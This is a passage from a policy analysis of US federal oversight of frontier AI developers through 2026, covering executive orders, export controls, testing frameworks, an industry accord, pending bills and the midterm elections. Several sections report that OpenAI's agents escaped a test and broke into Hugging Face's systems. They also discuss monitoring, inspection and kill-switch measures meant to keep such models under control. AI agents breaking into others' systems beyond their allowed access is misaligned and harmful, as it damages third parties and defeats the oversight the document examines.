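In all three cases, officials mostly extended powers they already had. NIH attached conditions to its grants. The NRC could give orders to every commercial reactor, so its response was broad and quick. Cambridge used its power to act against threats to public health. In 1977 and again in 2026, the government would have needed a new law to regulate private research, but public alarm did not lead to one.

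The American government starts with less authority over AI than it had over nuclear power. If an AI company had an accident as frightening as Three Mile Island, CAISI could ask for access to the model, but there would be no license to revoke. The administration could improvise, as it did with export controls on Anthropic's models, but export controls were not designed to supervise experiments.

### Does the comparison work for AI?

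Private funding makes the biology cases a poor guide to AI. Investors and customers pay for most frontier AI research, so no agency can impose safety rules as a condition of grants the companies need. The same problem also grew in biology. Scheffler estimates that commercial work soon accounted for at least 95% of the use of recombinant DNA, so the guidelines directly bound a shrinking share of it.

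Federal contracts could replace some of this leverage. The July 2026 pathogen policy applies to contracts as well as grants, and the government could similarly refuse to buy AI from companies that won't let inspectors observe their training runs. But a company with millions of private customers could turn down a federal contract much more easily than a medical school could give up NIH money.

The voluntary compliance of biotechnology companies may be less encouraging than it seems. They could work in a sealed room and still sell insulin, so the precautions probably cost them little compared with what they hoped to earn. An AI company that postpones a training run may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. It might still agree to report accidents or let outsiders test its models, since neither would necessarily delay its work much.

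Local rules would also be less effective for AI. Cambridge residents feared that an organism might escape into their own sewers, and Harvard was not going to move to another city. A town can refuse to host a data center, but if it tries to control what runs inside, the company can probably train the model somewhere else. An escaped AI model would also be no more dangerous to the data center's neighbors than to anyone else, so they have little reason to focus on that risk.

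Still, strict rules don't necessarily drive an industry away. Biotechnology grew in the Boston area under strict local rules, and the area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology research. Scheffler argues that the regulation helped by giving companies and their investors a predictable environment. The rules may deserve little of the credit, because Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies anyway.

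Nuclear power is a better comparison for monitoring, because frontier AI research also involves few companies and very large facilities. A data center that uses as much electricity as a town is harder to hide than a test tube. Placing two resident inspectors at each of ten companies would require only 20 people. Officials could also require companies to declare their largest training runs, and check these declarations against records of how the companies used their computers.

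But seeing the building doesn't reveal what the computers are doing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and the researchers may work hundreds of miles away. Nuclear inspectors also have detailed regulations to enforce, whereas AI inspectors would have few agreed standards for judging whether a training run is safe.

An inspector might also miss a problem that the company had missed. At Three Mile Island, an inspector looking at the same instruments as the operators would also have thought the valve was closed. OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an inspector who relied on OpenAI's monitoring might not have known either. Access to a laboratory is much more useful if inspectors can also run their own tests and install their own monitoring.

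AI may also be harder to declare safe than recombinant DNA was. Biologists relaxed their rules after years of experience with the same few organisms, especially *E. coli* K-12, whose basic biology changed little from year to year. But AI companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones. A year without an accident is some evidence that the current model is safe, but much weaker evidence about a successor with new abilities.

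## What led the White House to watch frontier AI developers?

The White House has responded to AI mostly with powers it already had, as American officials did when they became alarmed about genes, reactors and viruses. Congress has passed no law on frontier research, so presidents and their agencies have created almost all federal oversight of it. Security officials seem to have been the main force behind the June 2026 measures, though technology companies prompted one and weakened another. Voters probably had more influence on the accord that Trump signed with technology chiefs that September, five weeks before the midterm elections.

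The table places the main measures on the ladder of oversight.

| Measure | Rung | Can a developer refuse? | Does it reach training or internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 to January 2025 | Mandatory reporting | No | Yes, very large training runs |
| CAISI's testing agreements, since 2024 | Government testing | Yes | Partly, because CAISI tests some unreleased models |
| Trump's order, June 2, 2026 | Government testing | Yes | Only if a developer invites officials in early |
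| Export-control directive, June 12 to 30, 2026 | Power to halt | No | It cut off foreign employees but didn't limit training |
| Accord, September 29, 2026 | Independent audit | Yes | Possibly, through companies' internal controls |

Only two of these measures bound a company that didn't want to cooperate, and neither is still in force.

### A reporting duty that one president could end

President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required developers to report very large training runs to the government, so officials could learn about a model while a company was still training it. None of Trump's measures has required such reports.

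It is hard to say whether pressure from voters, officials or companies moved Biden to act, because the timing fits each equally well. His order came seven months after the open letter calling for a pause and five months after scientists and chief executives warned of extinction, while the public was also growing more worried.

Linklaters saw the revocation in January 2025 as a sign that Trump wanted lighter regulation, and in his June 2026 order he still praised his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had put on developers. Voters apparently had little to do with the revocation, since in 2023 most of them had wanted AI development to slow down.

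Trump's officials kept the government's ability to test models. In June 2025 they renamed the AI Safety Institute, created in 2023, as CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. But he also told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to test models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. When a worrying model appeared the next year, the government already had people who knew how to examine it.

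### Mythos gave officials a problem they understood

In April 2026, Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model whose preview version had found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. The company said the model was too dangerous to release to the public (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). It at first gave Mythos to only about 50 organizations.

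Officials could see why this mattered without a theory about machines escaping human control. A hospital and a federal agency might use the same browser, which has a flaw its maker doesn't know about. If defenders get Mythos first, they can find and fix the flaw, but if attackers get the model first, they can break into both places before a fix exists. Over the following month, Mythos worried governments, banks and utility companies, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

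The White House became more involved in testing at about the same time. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI. That spring, officials also briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order. Tom's Hardware reported that an early, unsigned draft would have made government vetting of new models mandatory. Considering a mandatory review was a big change for the administration, which had spent its first year removing requirements on AI developers.

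In May, CAISI reached testing agreements with three more developers and renegotiated its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or missing safeguards, so its staff can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations.

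The agreements are weaker evidence of Mythos's influence than the draft order. The administration had promised in July 2025 to work with companies to test their models for national security risks, nine months before anyone outside Anthropic had much reason to think about Mythos. Mythos may only have made officials and companies move faster. By contrast, press reports in May named Mythos as the catalyst for the mandatory review officials were considering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

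Despite their alarm, officials also made testing harder for themselves by pushing out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. They reportedly did so because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and had given up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country for the job. Officials would have had good reason to keep him if dangerous models had been their only concern.

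### How the June order got weaker

AI executives had invitations to watch Trump sign the order on May 21, but calls from Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly led him to back out. Trump said he didn't want the government to slow down innovation. He signed a revised order in private on June 2.

Accounts differ on how much the order changed in those twelve days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the May draft "nearly identical" to the final order, while the lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), calls the final order "scaled-back". Both descriptions are reasonable if the structure stayed the same and the government's period of access shrank from 90 days to 30. Mondaq (2026) considers the shorter access period the most significant revision and describes it as a compromise between people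 in the administration worried about national security and people who opposed regulation.

Over the spring, the plan changed from compulsory vetting to voluntary access, which was then reduced. Security officials apparently wanted the measure, and technology leaders and their allies weakened it. Accounts of the plan hardly mention voters. This may be partly because reporters usually learn about White House disputes from insiders, who talk more about one another than about the public.

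The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the published order, sets out how the arrangement should work:

1. Officials develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on passes that threshold.
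4. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, uses it to write code and run experiments until September, and plans to share it with partners on October 1. The 30-day window would open at the start of September, after months of internal use. The company could tell officials earlier, because it can ask about models still under development, but it doesn't have to tell them at all.

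The rest of the order is mostly about defending computers. It gives agencies 30 days to prioritize protecting their own systems, sets up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and tells prosecutors to give priority to AI-assisted hacking. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI as the reasons for the order. These reasons closely match the order's contents, though governments don't always give their real ones. The order does nothing about AI's effect on jobs, which is voters' main worry.

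Steady public concern can't easily explain a sudden change of policy, whereas Mythos was new. By May most voters called federal action on AI urgent, but fear for humankind's future had been about as widespread in August 2025, shortly after the administration removed "safety" from CAISI's name. This argument would be weaker if AI had become much more important to voters between August 2025 and June 2026, even though they were no more afraid of it. It probably had become somewhat more important, although answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem don't show an increase.

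The order's clause on licensing only stops officials from using the section on frontier models to justify a license. It doesn't forbid them to use other laws, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had just launched Fable 5 to make Mythos's capabilities available to the public. The ban applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

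CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied with the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. If Anthropic had no reliable way to do this, it could only enforce a ban on some customers by cutting off all of them.

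The government's letter gave no details of its national security concern, but Anthropic thought officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards (a jailbreak). Press reports support this. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) says that Amazon and other companies had warned the Commerce Department about the problem. If the reports are right, these warnings alarmed officials, who then issued the directive. The public can't have contributed much, because Fable was so new that few people outside the industry could have had an opinion about its safeguards.

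It is less clear whether the companies were mainly worried about safety. Amazon sells AI models too, so the warning may have helped it commercially even if the danger was real.

The administration's dispute with Anthropic is another possible motive. In January, the Pentagon canceled a $200 million deal because the company would not let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. The Pentagon later labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Officials may have been quicker to suspect its models than those of a company they liked.

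But the dispute can't be the whole explanation, because the government also influenced the release of a rival's model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed its wider release after discussions with officials. OpenAI had better relations with the Pentagon and had taken on classified work of the kind Anthropic lost. The dispute may explain why the government gave Anthropic a directive but held discussions with OpenAI.

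The government relaxed the controls in two stages. In late June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to around 100 American organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols, standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". These terms could affect Anthropic long after the directive ended.

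Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Less than a month earlier, Trump had signed an order stating that nothing in its frontier-model section authorized a preclearance requirement. At least for this model, the government had something very similar to preclearance in practice.

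The directive was the strongest federal action against a frontier developer, but it gave officials little information about frontier research. It stopped foreign researchers at Anthropic from using the company's best models in their work, but neither Anthropic's description of the directive nor the terms in Lutnick's letter included any limit on what the company could train next. Officials could cut off users' access to a finished model without knowing whether Anthropic was already building a more dangerous one.

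### A testing framework that the public can't read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished almost exactly on time. On August 3, a White House official said it was complete and that industry representatives would discuss it at a meeting the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials were already working to that deadline when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The incident might have influenced the framework's contents, but officials would have written one anyway.

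CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that the White House didn't publish the framework, and that neither officials nor companies have to release the results of a review or even say whether one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". Voters have little other information about how thoroughly officials examined Astra.

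Two nonprofits tried to obtain more information. The Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. The Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

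This secrecy is fairly good evidence that officials didn't create the framework to please voters, because a government that wants credit for making AI safer has to tell people what it is doing. Officials have a good reason to hide some details, since attackers could learn from the government's cyber tests which capabilities officials worry about most. But that doesn't explain why companies can keep their participation secret too.

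### Did voters bring about the September accord?

The voluntary accord of September 29 looks much more like a response to public concern than the June order does. Trump signed the order in private but presented the accord at a White House event with six of the most powerful technology companies. Meta head Mark Zuckerberg spoke there about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord also came shortly before congressional elections.

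On the same occasion, Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to his order, the new name better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to solve a branding problem, and cites a poll in which 79% of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models. A new name does not stop cyberattacks, so the change only makes sense as an attempt to influence public opinion of AI.

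But the timing fits other explanations about as well. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Officials and executives had also heard the September warnings from inside the industry. A few days after the accord, Trump announced a task force. The TechRadar article *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* attributes it to pressure from lawmakers and AI executives.

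The companies also had their own reasons to sign, because a voluntary accord could reassure customers and staff and might persuade Congress that a law was unnecessary. This strategy could fail, because the White House was considering making the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine.

The accord only partly matches what voters want. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, none of which would protect a truck driver's job or make a data center quieter. However, the companies later agreed to announce controls that would stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", and most adults polled in October saw a high risk of AI hacking. Voters, officials and the companies had all just seen AI agents get into systems this way, so this overlap doesn't show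 which group the accord was meant to reassure.

The administration continued working on the accord after the election. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the six companies on December 3 and announced several deadlines. By December 31, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce the new controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that checks its compliance. This continued work suggests that the accord was more than a campaign event, though Trump still had political reasons to show that he was doing something, since Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress.

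Public pressure therefore explains the accord better than it explains the June measures, but it mostly explains when and how publicly Trump announced the accord. Without worried voters, he might have left the companies to make these promises themselves.

The accord may reach further into frontier research than the June order, even though no law enforces it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a company that monitors its models only after release would miss a similar incident. To examine the new controls properly, an auditor would have to look at what models do inside the company. But the companies hire these auditors, and none of the deadlines CNA reports requires anyone to send the findings to the government. An auditor could therefore discover a serious problem during training without any official hearing about it.

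### Security officials take on more of the work

On October 4, Trump announced the task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with officials including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should have in oversight. Its work includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches.

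The task force's job is to make recommendations, so it doesn't yet fit any level of oversight. Its review of breach reporting could matter a lot for frontier research. If companies had to report every serious incident, officials would learn about failures during testing. A rule limited to incidents that harmed outsiders would leave out those that stayed inside a laboratory.

The task force plans to hear from consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This gives people outside government a way to be heard, but security officials have the most important jobs. In November, Clayton also became temporary head of the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms a permanent director, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's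 *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026), which is based on Axios. That office had refused to release documents about the testing framework.

CAISI has been losing some of its independence from the White House. The administration renamed it again after the switch to "Super Intelligence", and in October was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could make testing more influential, because experts who find a dangerous capability would be closer to the people who can act on it. It could also let political advisers interfere more easily, as they apparently did when they removed Burns.

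CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, although some members of Congress have drafted bills to give it one. A future president who lost interest in testing frontier models could shut the center down as easily as Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement.

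## Why has wide support for AI rules not produced a federal law?

In a survey from early 2026, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI (cited in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). A law would be harder for a president to undo than an executive order, but the Republicans who ran Congress in 2025 and 2026 mostly didn't want binding rules. The lawmakers who did want them disagreed about whether a federal law should replace state laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump will still be able to veto their bills.

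### Most bills stalled before a vote

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It ranged from teacher training to safety rules for the largest models. Its authors split it into smaller bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Eleven of these bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

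The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House sent it to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a bill that recombined the separate parts.

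Splitting the draft let the easier parts advance, but it also separated the most contentious part from provisions that many members wanted. A legislator who wants AI training for teachers in her district no longer has to accept rules on catastrophic risk to get it.

Republican leaders were in no hurry either. In mid-September, just after the industry's own warnings, House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but wasn't sure it would gain support. Several senators said their party hardly discussed AI regulation at its policy lunch that week. If so, the issue got little attention from the people who decided what the Senate would vote on, even while it was getting heavy news coverage.

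Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies would control themselves. Unanimous consent skips most of the usual steps, but a single senator can block it by objecting. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026) that passing a broader AI bill before the midterms would be impossible.

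Congress can move faster on other parts of the AI debate. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from some of the costs of powering data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. The vote is weak evidence that voters' anger about electricity bills moved the Senate, because companies that want to build also like easier permits. But it shows that a bill touching on AI can get well over 60 votes when it offers something to both sides.

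### The fight over state laws

The FRONTIER Act was also meant to offer something to both sides. Safety advocates would get federal rules, and the industry would get preemption, meaning federal law would displace state laws on the same matter. Preemption has caused more trouble than any other part of the bill.

The dispute goes back to 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1 of that year. The vote did not settle what Congress would do instead, because senators who wanted strict federal rules and senators who wanted states left alone could both vote for removal.

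Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

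The administration also lobbied states directly. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

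Supporters of preemption worry that companies will have to follow 50 different sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate mostly reflects the group's own assumptions. The group's president, Matt Schruers, also argues that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses. That is a reasonable concern for AI products, but it hardly applies to frontier research, because any company with the money to train one of the largest models can also pay lawyers in several states.

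Opponents worry that Congress will block state laws and then fail to update its own. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said one signer, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports a similar argument from Brad Carson, who runs an advocacy group and co-founded the political network Public First. He argued that states had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled.

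The July version of the FRONTIER Act is narrower than the June draft, but it still covers the main subjects of state laws on frontier safety. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. Roll Call reports that the bill's preemption would last three years, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no time limit, so the July version may be stricter than the draft in that respect.

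On November 19, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum. Suppose the federal law requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and one state then passes a 24-hour deadline and another a 15-day deadline. The July version would block both state rules. Trahan's revision would allow the 24-hour deadline, because it is more protective, but block the 15-day one. Courts would probably have to decide harder cases, such as a state law that requires faster reports but exempts incidents inside a company.

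The revision may be easier for Democrats to support. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. But the revision also removes much of what the industry and its Republican allies would get from the bill. According to a Politico story cited by Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

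### Did AI decide any race in the midterms?

Lawmakers might have been more willing to compromise if the midterms had shown that opposing AI rules loses votes. Two rival networks of political groups spent heavily on the elections to sway lawmakers on AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. The table uses post-election figures from NDTV Profit.

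| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's record looks much better, but many of its candidates ran in safe seats. A group that backed 40 certain winners and eight candidates in close races could lose seven of those races and still report 41 wins out of 48.

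Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The rest included $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries, mostly competitive ones. In the general election, though, the larger network spent modestly and mostly in safe seats.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races rather than safe seats, which seems to contradict this. But that figure combines AI groups with cryptocurrency groups, which spent more than $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone and were much less cautious than the AI groups.

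One possible reason is that AI money had become embarrassing. A researcher at Public Citizen, which monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centers. Another possible reason is that safe seats are a good investment for a group that mainly wants to block laws. A donation that doesn't change an election's result can still get a lobbyist a meeting with someone who will be in Congress for years.

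The networks' biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in June for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost the primary. According to federal records, the networks spent a combined $21.3 million for and against him, more than 40% of what they spent on all primaries. Public First spent nearly twice as much helping him as Leading the Future spent attacking him, so either the attacks were far more effective per dollar or he lost mostly for other reasons.

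The victory also cost Leading the Future financial support. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and in October the network's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again. A legislator could reasonably conclude from Bores's case that writing an AI law attracts millions of dollars in attacks, or that the people behind such attacks soon regret them.

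Leading the Future spent about $4.1 million supporting Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, in one of the year's biggest surprises. However, Democrats also won Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas. AI groups had spent only $81,000 on the Republican in Kansas, so a Republican could apparently lose in a conservative state without a backlash against AI money.

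Democrats did so well everywhere that it is hard to find a general-election race that AI clearly decided. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, took the Senate 56 to 44 and gained six governorships. Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law, unseated a Republican whom Public First had spent $600,000 opposing, but many Democrats also won difficult races without its help. In Michigan, William Lawrence won a House seat after a campaign centered on data centers, in which he also called for a pause in AI development. His victory shows that a candidate can call for a pause and still win in a good year for his party, but not that the call won him any votes.

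Comparing candidates would provide better evidence. If Democrats did eight points better than usual in most conservative states but 14 points better in South Carolina, something local would have to explain the other six points, possibly AI money. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) plausibly credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats, but that anger is only loosely connected to frontier research.

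Primaries are more informative because a national swing toward one party can't explain their results. Public First was a major supporter of Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who helps lead her party's House commission on AI. She won her primary so narrowly that the money may well have decided the race. But her opponent was a progressive who might have been just as willing to regulate AI companies, so the effect on AI policy could still have been small.

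Even if AI as an issue did not change any results, politicians' beliefs about the election could affect legislation. In the syndicated report that NDTV Profit carried, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members of Congress would fear voters more than pro-AI money. He works for a progressive advocacy group and wants this to be true, but some politicians have acted as if it were. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's new Republican governor, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

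### The votes Democrats still need

The Democratic majorities are big enough to pass a bill in the House but not to make it law over Republican objections. In the Senate, opponents can usually hold up a bill by refusing to end debate (a filibuster) unless 60 senators vote to end it. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The table assumes that everyone votes and that every Democrat, including the independents who sit with the party, votes yes.

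| Step | House votes needed | Democrats short by | Senate votes needed | Democrats short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill by simple majority | 218 | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| End a filibuster | Not applicable | Not applicable | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto | 290 | 31 | 67 | 11 |

The gap in the House could shrink to 28, because the reported totals leave three seats unassigned. Even then, overriding a veto would require votes from roughly one in six House Republicans and one in four Republican senators.

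Winning over four Republican senators seems possible. Josh Hawley already has a bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would make the Energy Department test advanced AI. Finding 31 House Republicans willing to defy Trump would be much harder. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November, at least three of them Democrats, so at most nine Republicans sponsored it, including Obernolte. More Republicans would probably vote for the bill than sponsor it, but voting to override a president from their own party would be harder for them than voting for the bill.

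Some Democrats may not vote yes either. Leaders of the party's House commission on AI said the June draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, says federal legislation should preserve American innovation and competitiveness.

A budget bill can avoid the filibuster, so the 2025 moratorium could have passed the Senate as part of one with a simple majority. But Senate rules largely limit such bills to taxes and spending, so a duty to report dangerous experiments probably wouldn't qualify. Trump could also veto a budget bill.

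Trump might not veto every AI bill. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and he could probably accept some reporting and testing in exchange for preemption. Democrats face a tradeoff because strong preemption makes him more likely to sign a bill but loses votes in their own party, while Trahan's revision does the opposite.

These obstacles also protect existing laws. If Congress passed a reporting requirement for frontier developers, a later president could enforce it weakly but couldn't repeal it alone, whereas Trump revoked Biden's executive order himself. Industry allies would need to get a repeal through the same committees and past the filibuster.

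### What would the bills let officials see or stop?

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of a model. This would apply if an unreleased model escaped a test and broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

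The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require a developer to be able to shut down its model. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

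| Bill | What officials would learn | What the law could stop | Does it reach training? | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Serious incidents, risks from internal use, auditors' findings | Development, release or internal use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Trahan's proposed revision | The same, plus more incidents and AI's role in building new AI | No announced change | Yes | Yes |
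| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Little until the new agency exists | Release of superintelligence, and advanced development during the pause | Yes | Mainly by pausing development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Little | Systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents | Only after an incident | Possibly, after an incident |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give officials the most information. It would apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the duties would increase with a company's size. Large developers would have to undergo a yearly audit and normally send the government a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. The very largest would also have to give a licensed outside organization access to their staff, systems and unredacted records, and that organization would report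 to the Commerce Department at least every six months.

But the audits and quarterly summaries would apply only to large developers, defined as those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years. A laboratory with $20 billion from investors and nothing to sell would therefore be exempt, however dangerous its research was. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the government could still suspend its work, but officials would be much less likely to notice a problem beforehand. The department could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

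The outside organizations would also accept a company's safety precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under this forgiving standard, a developer that expects its model to cure several cancers could defend a risk that most people would refuse to take.

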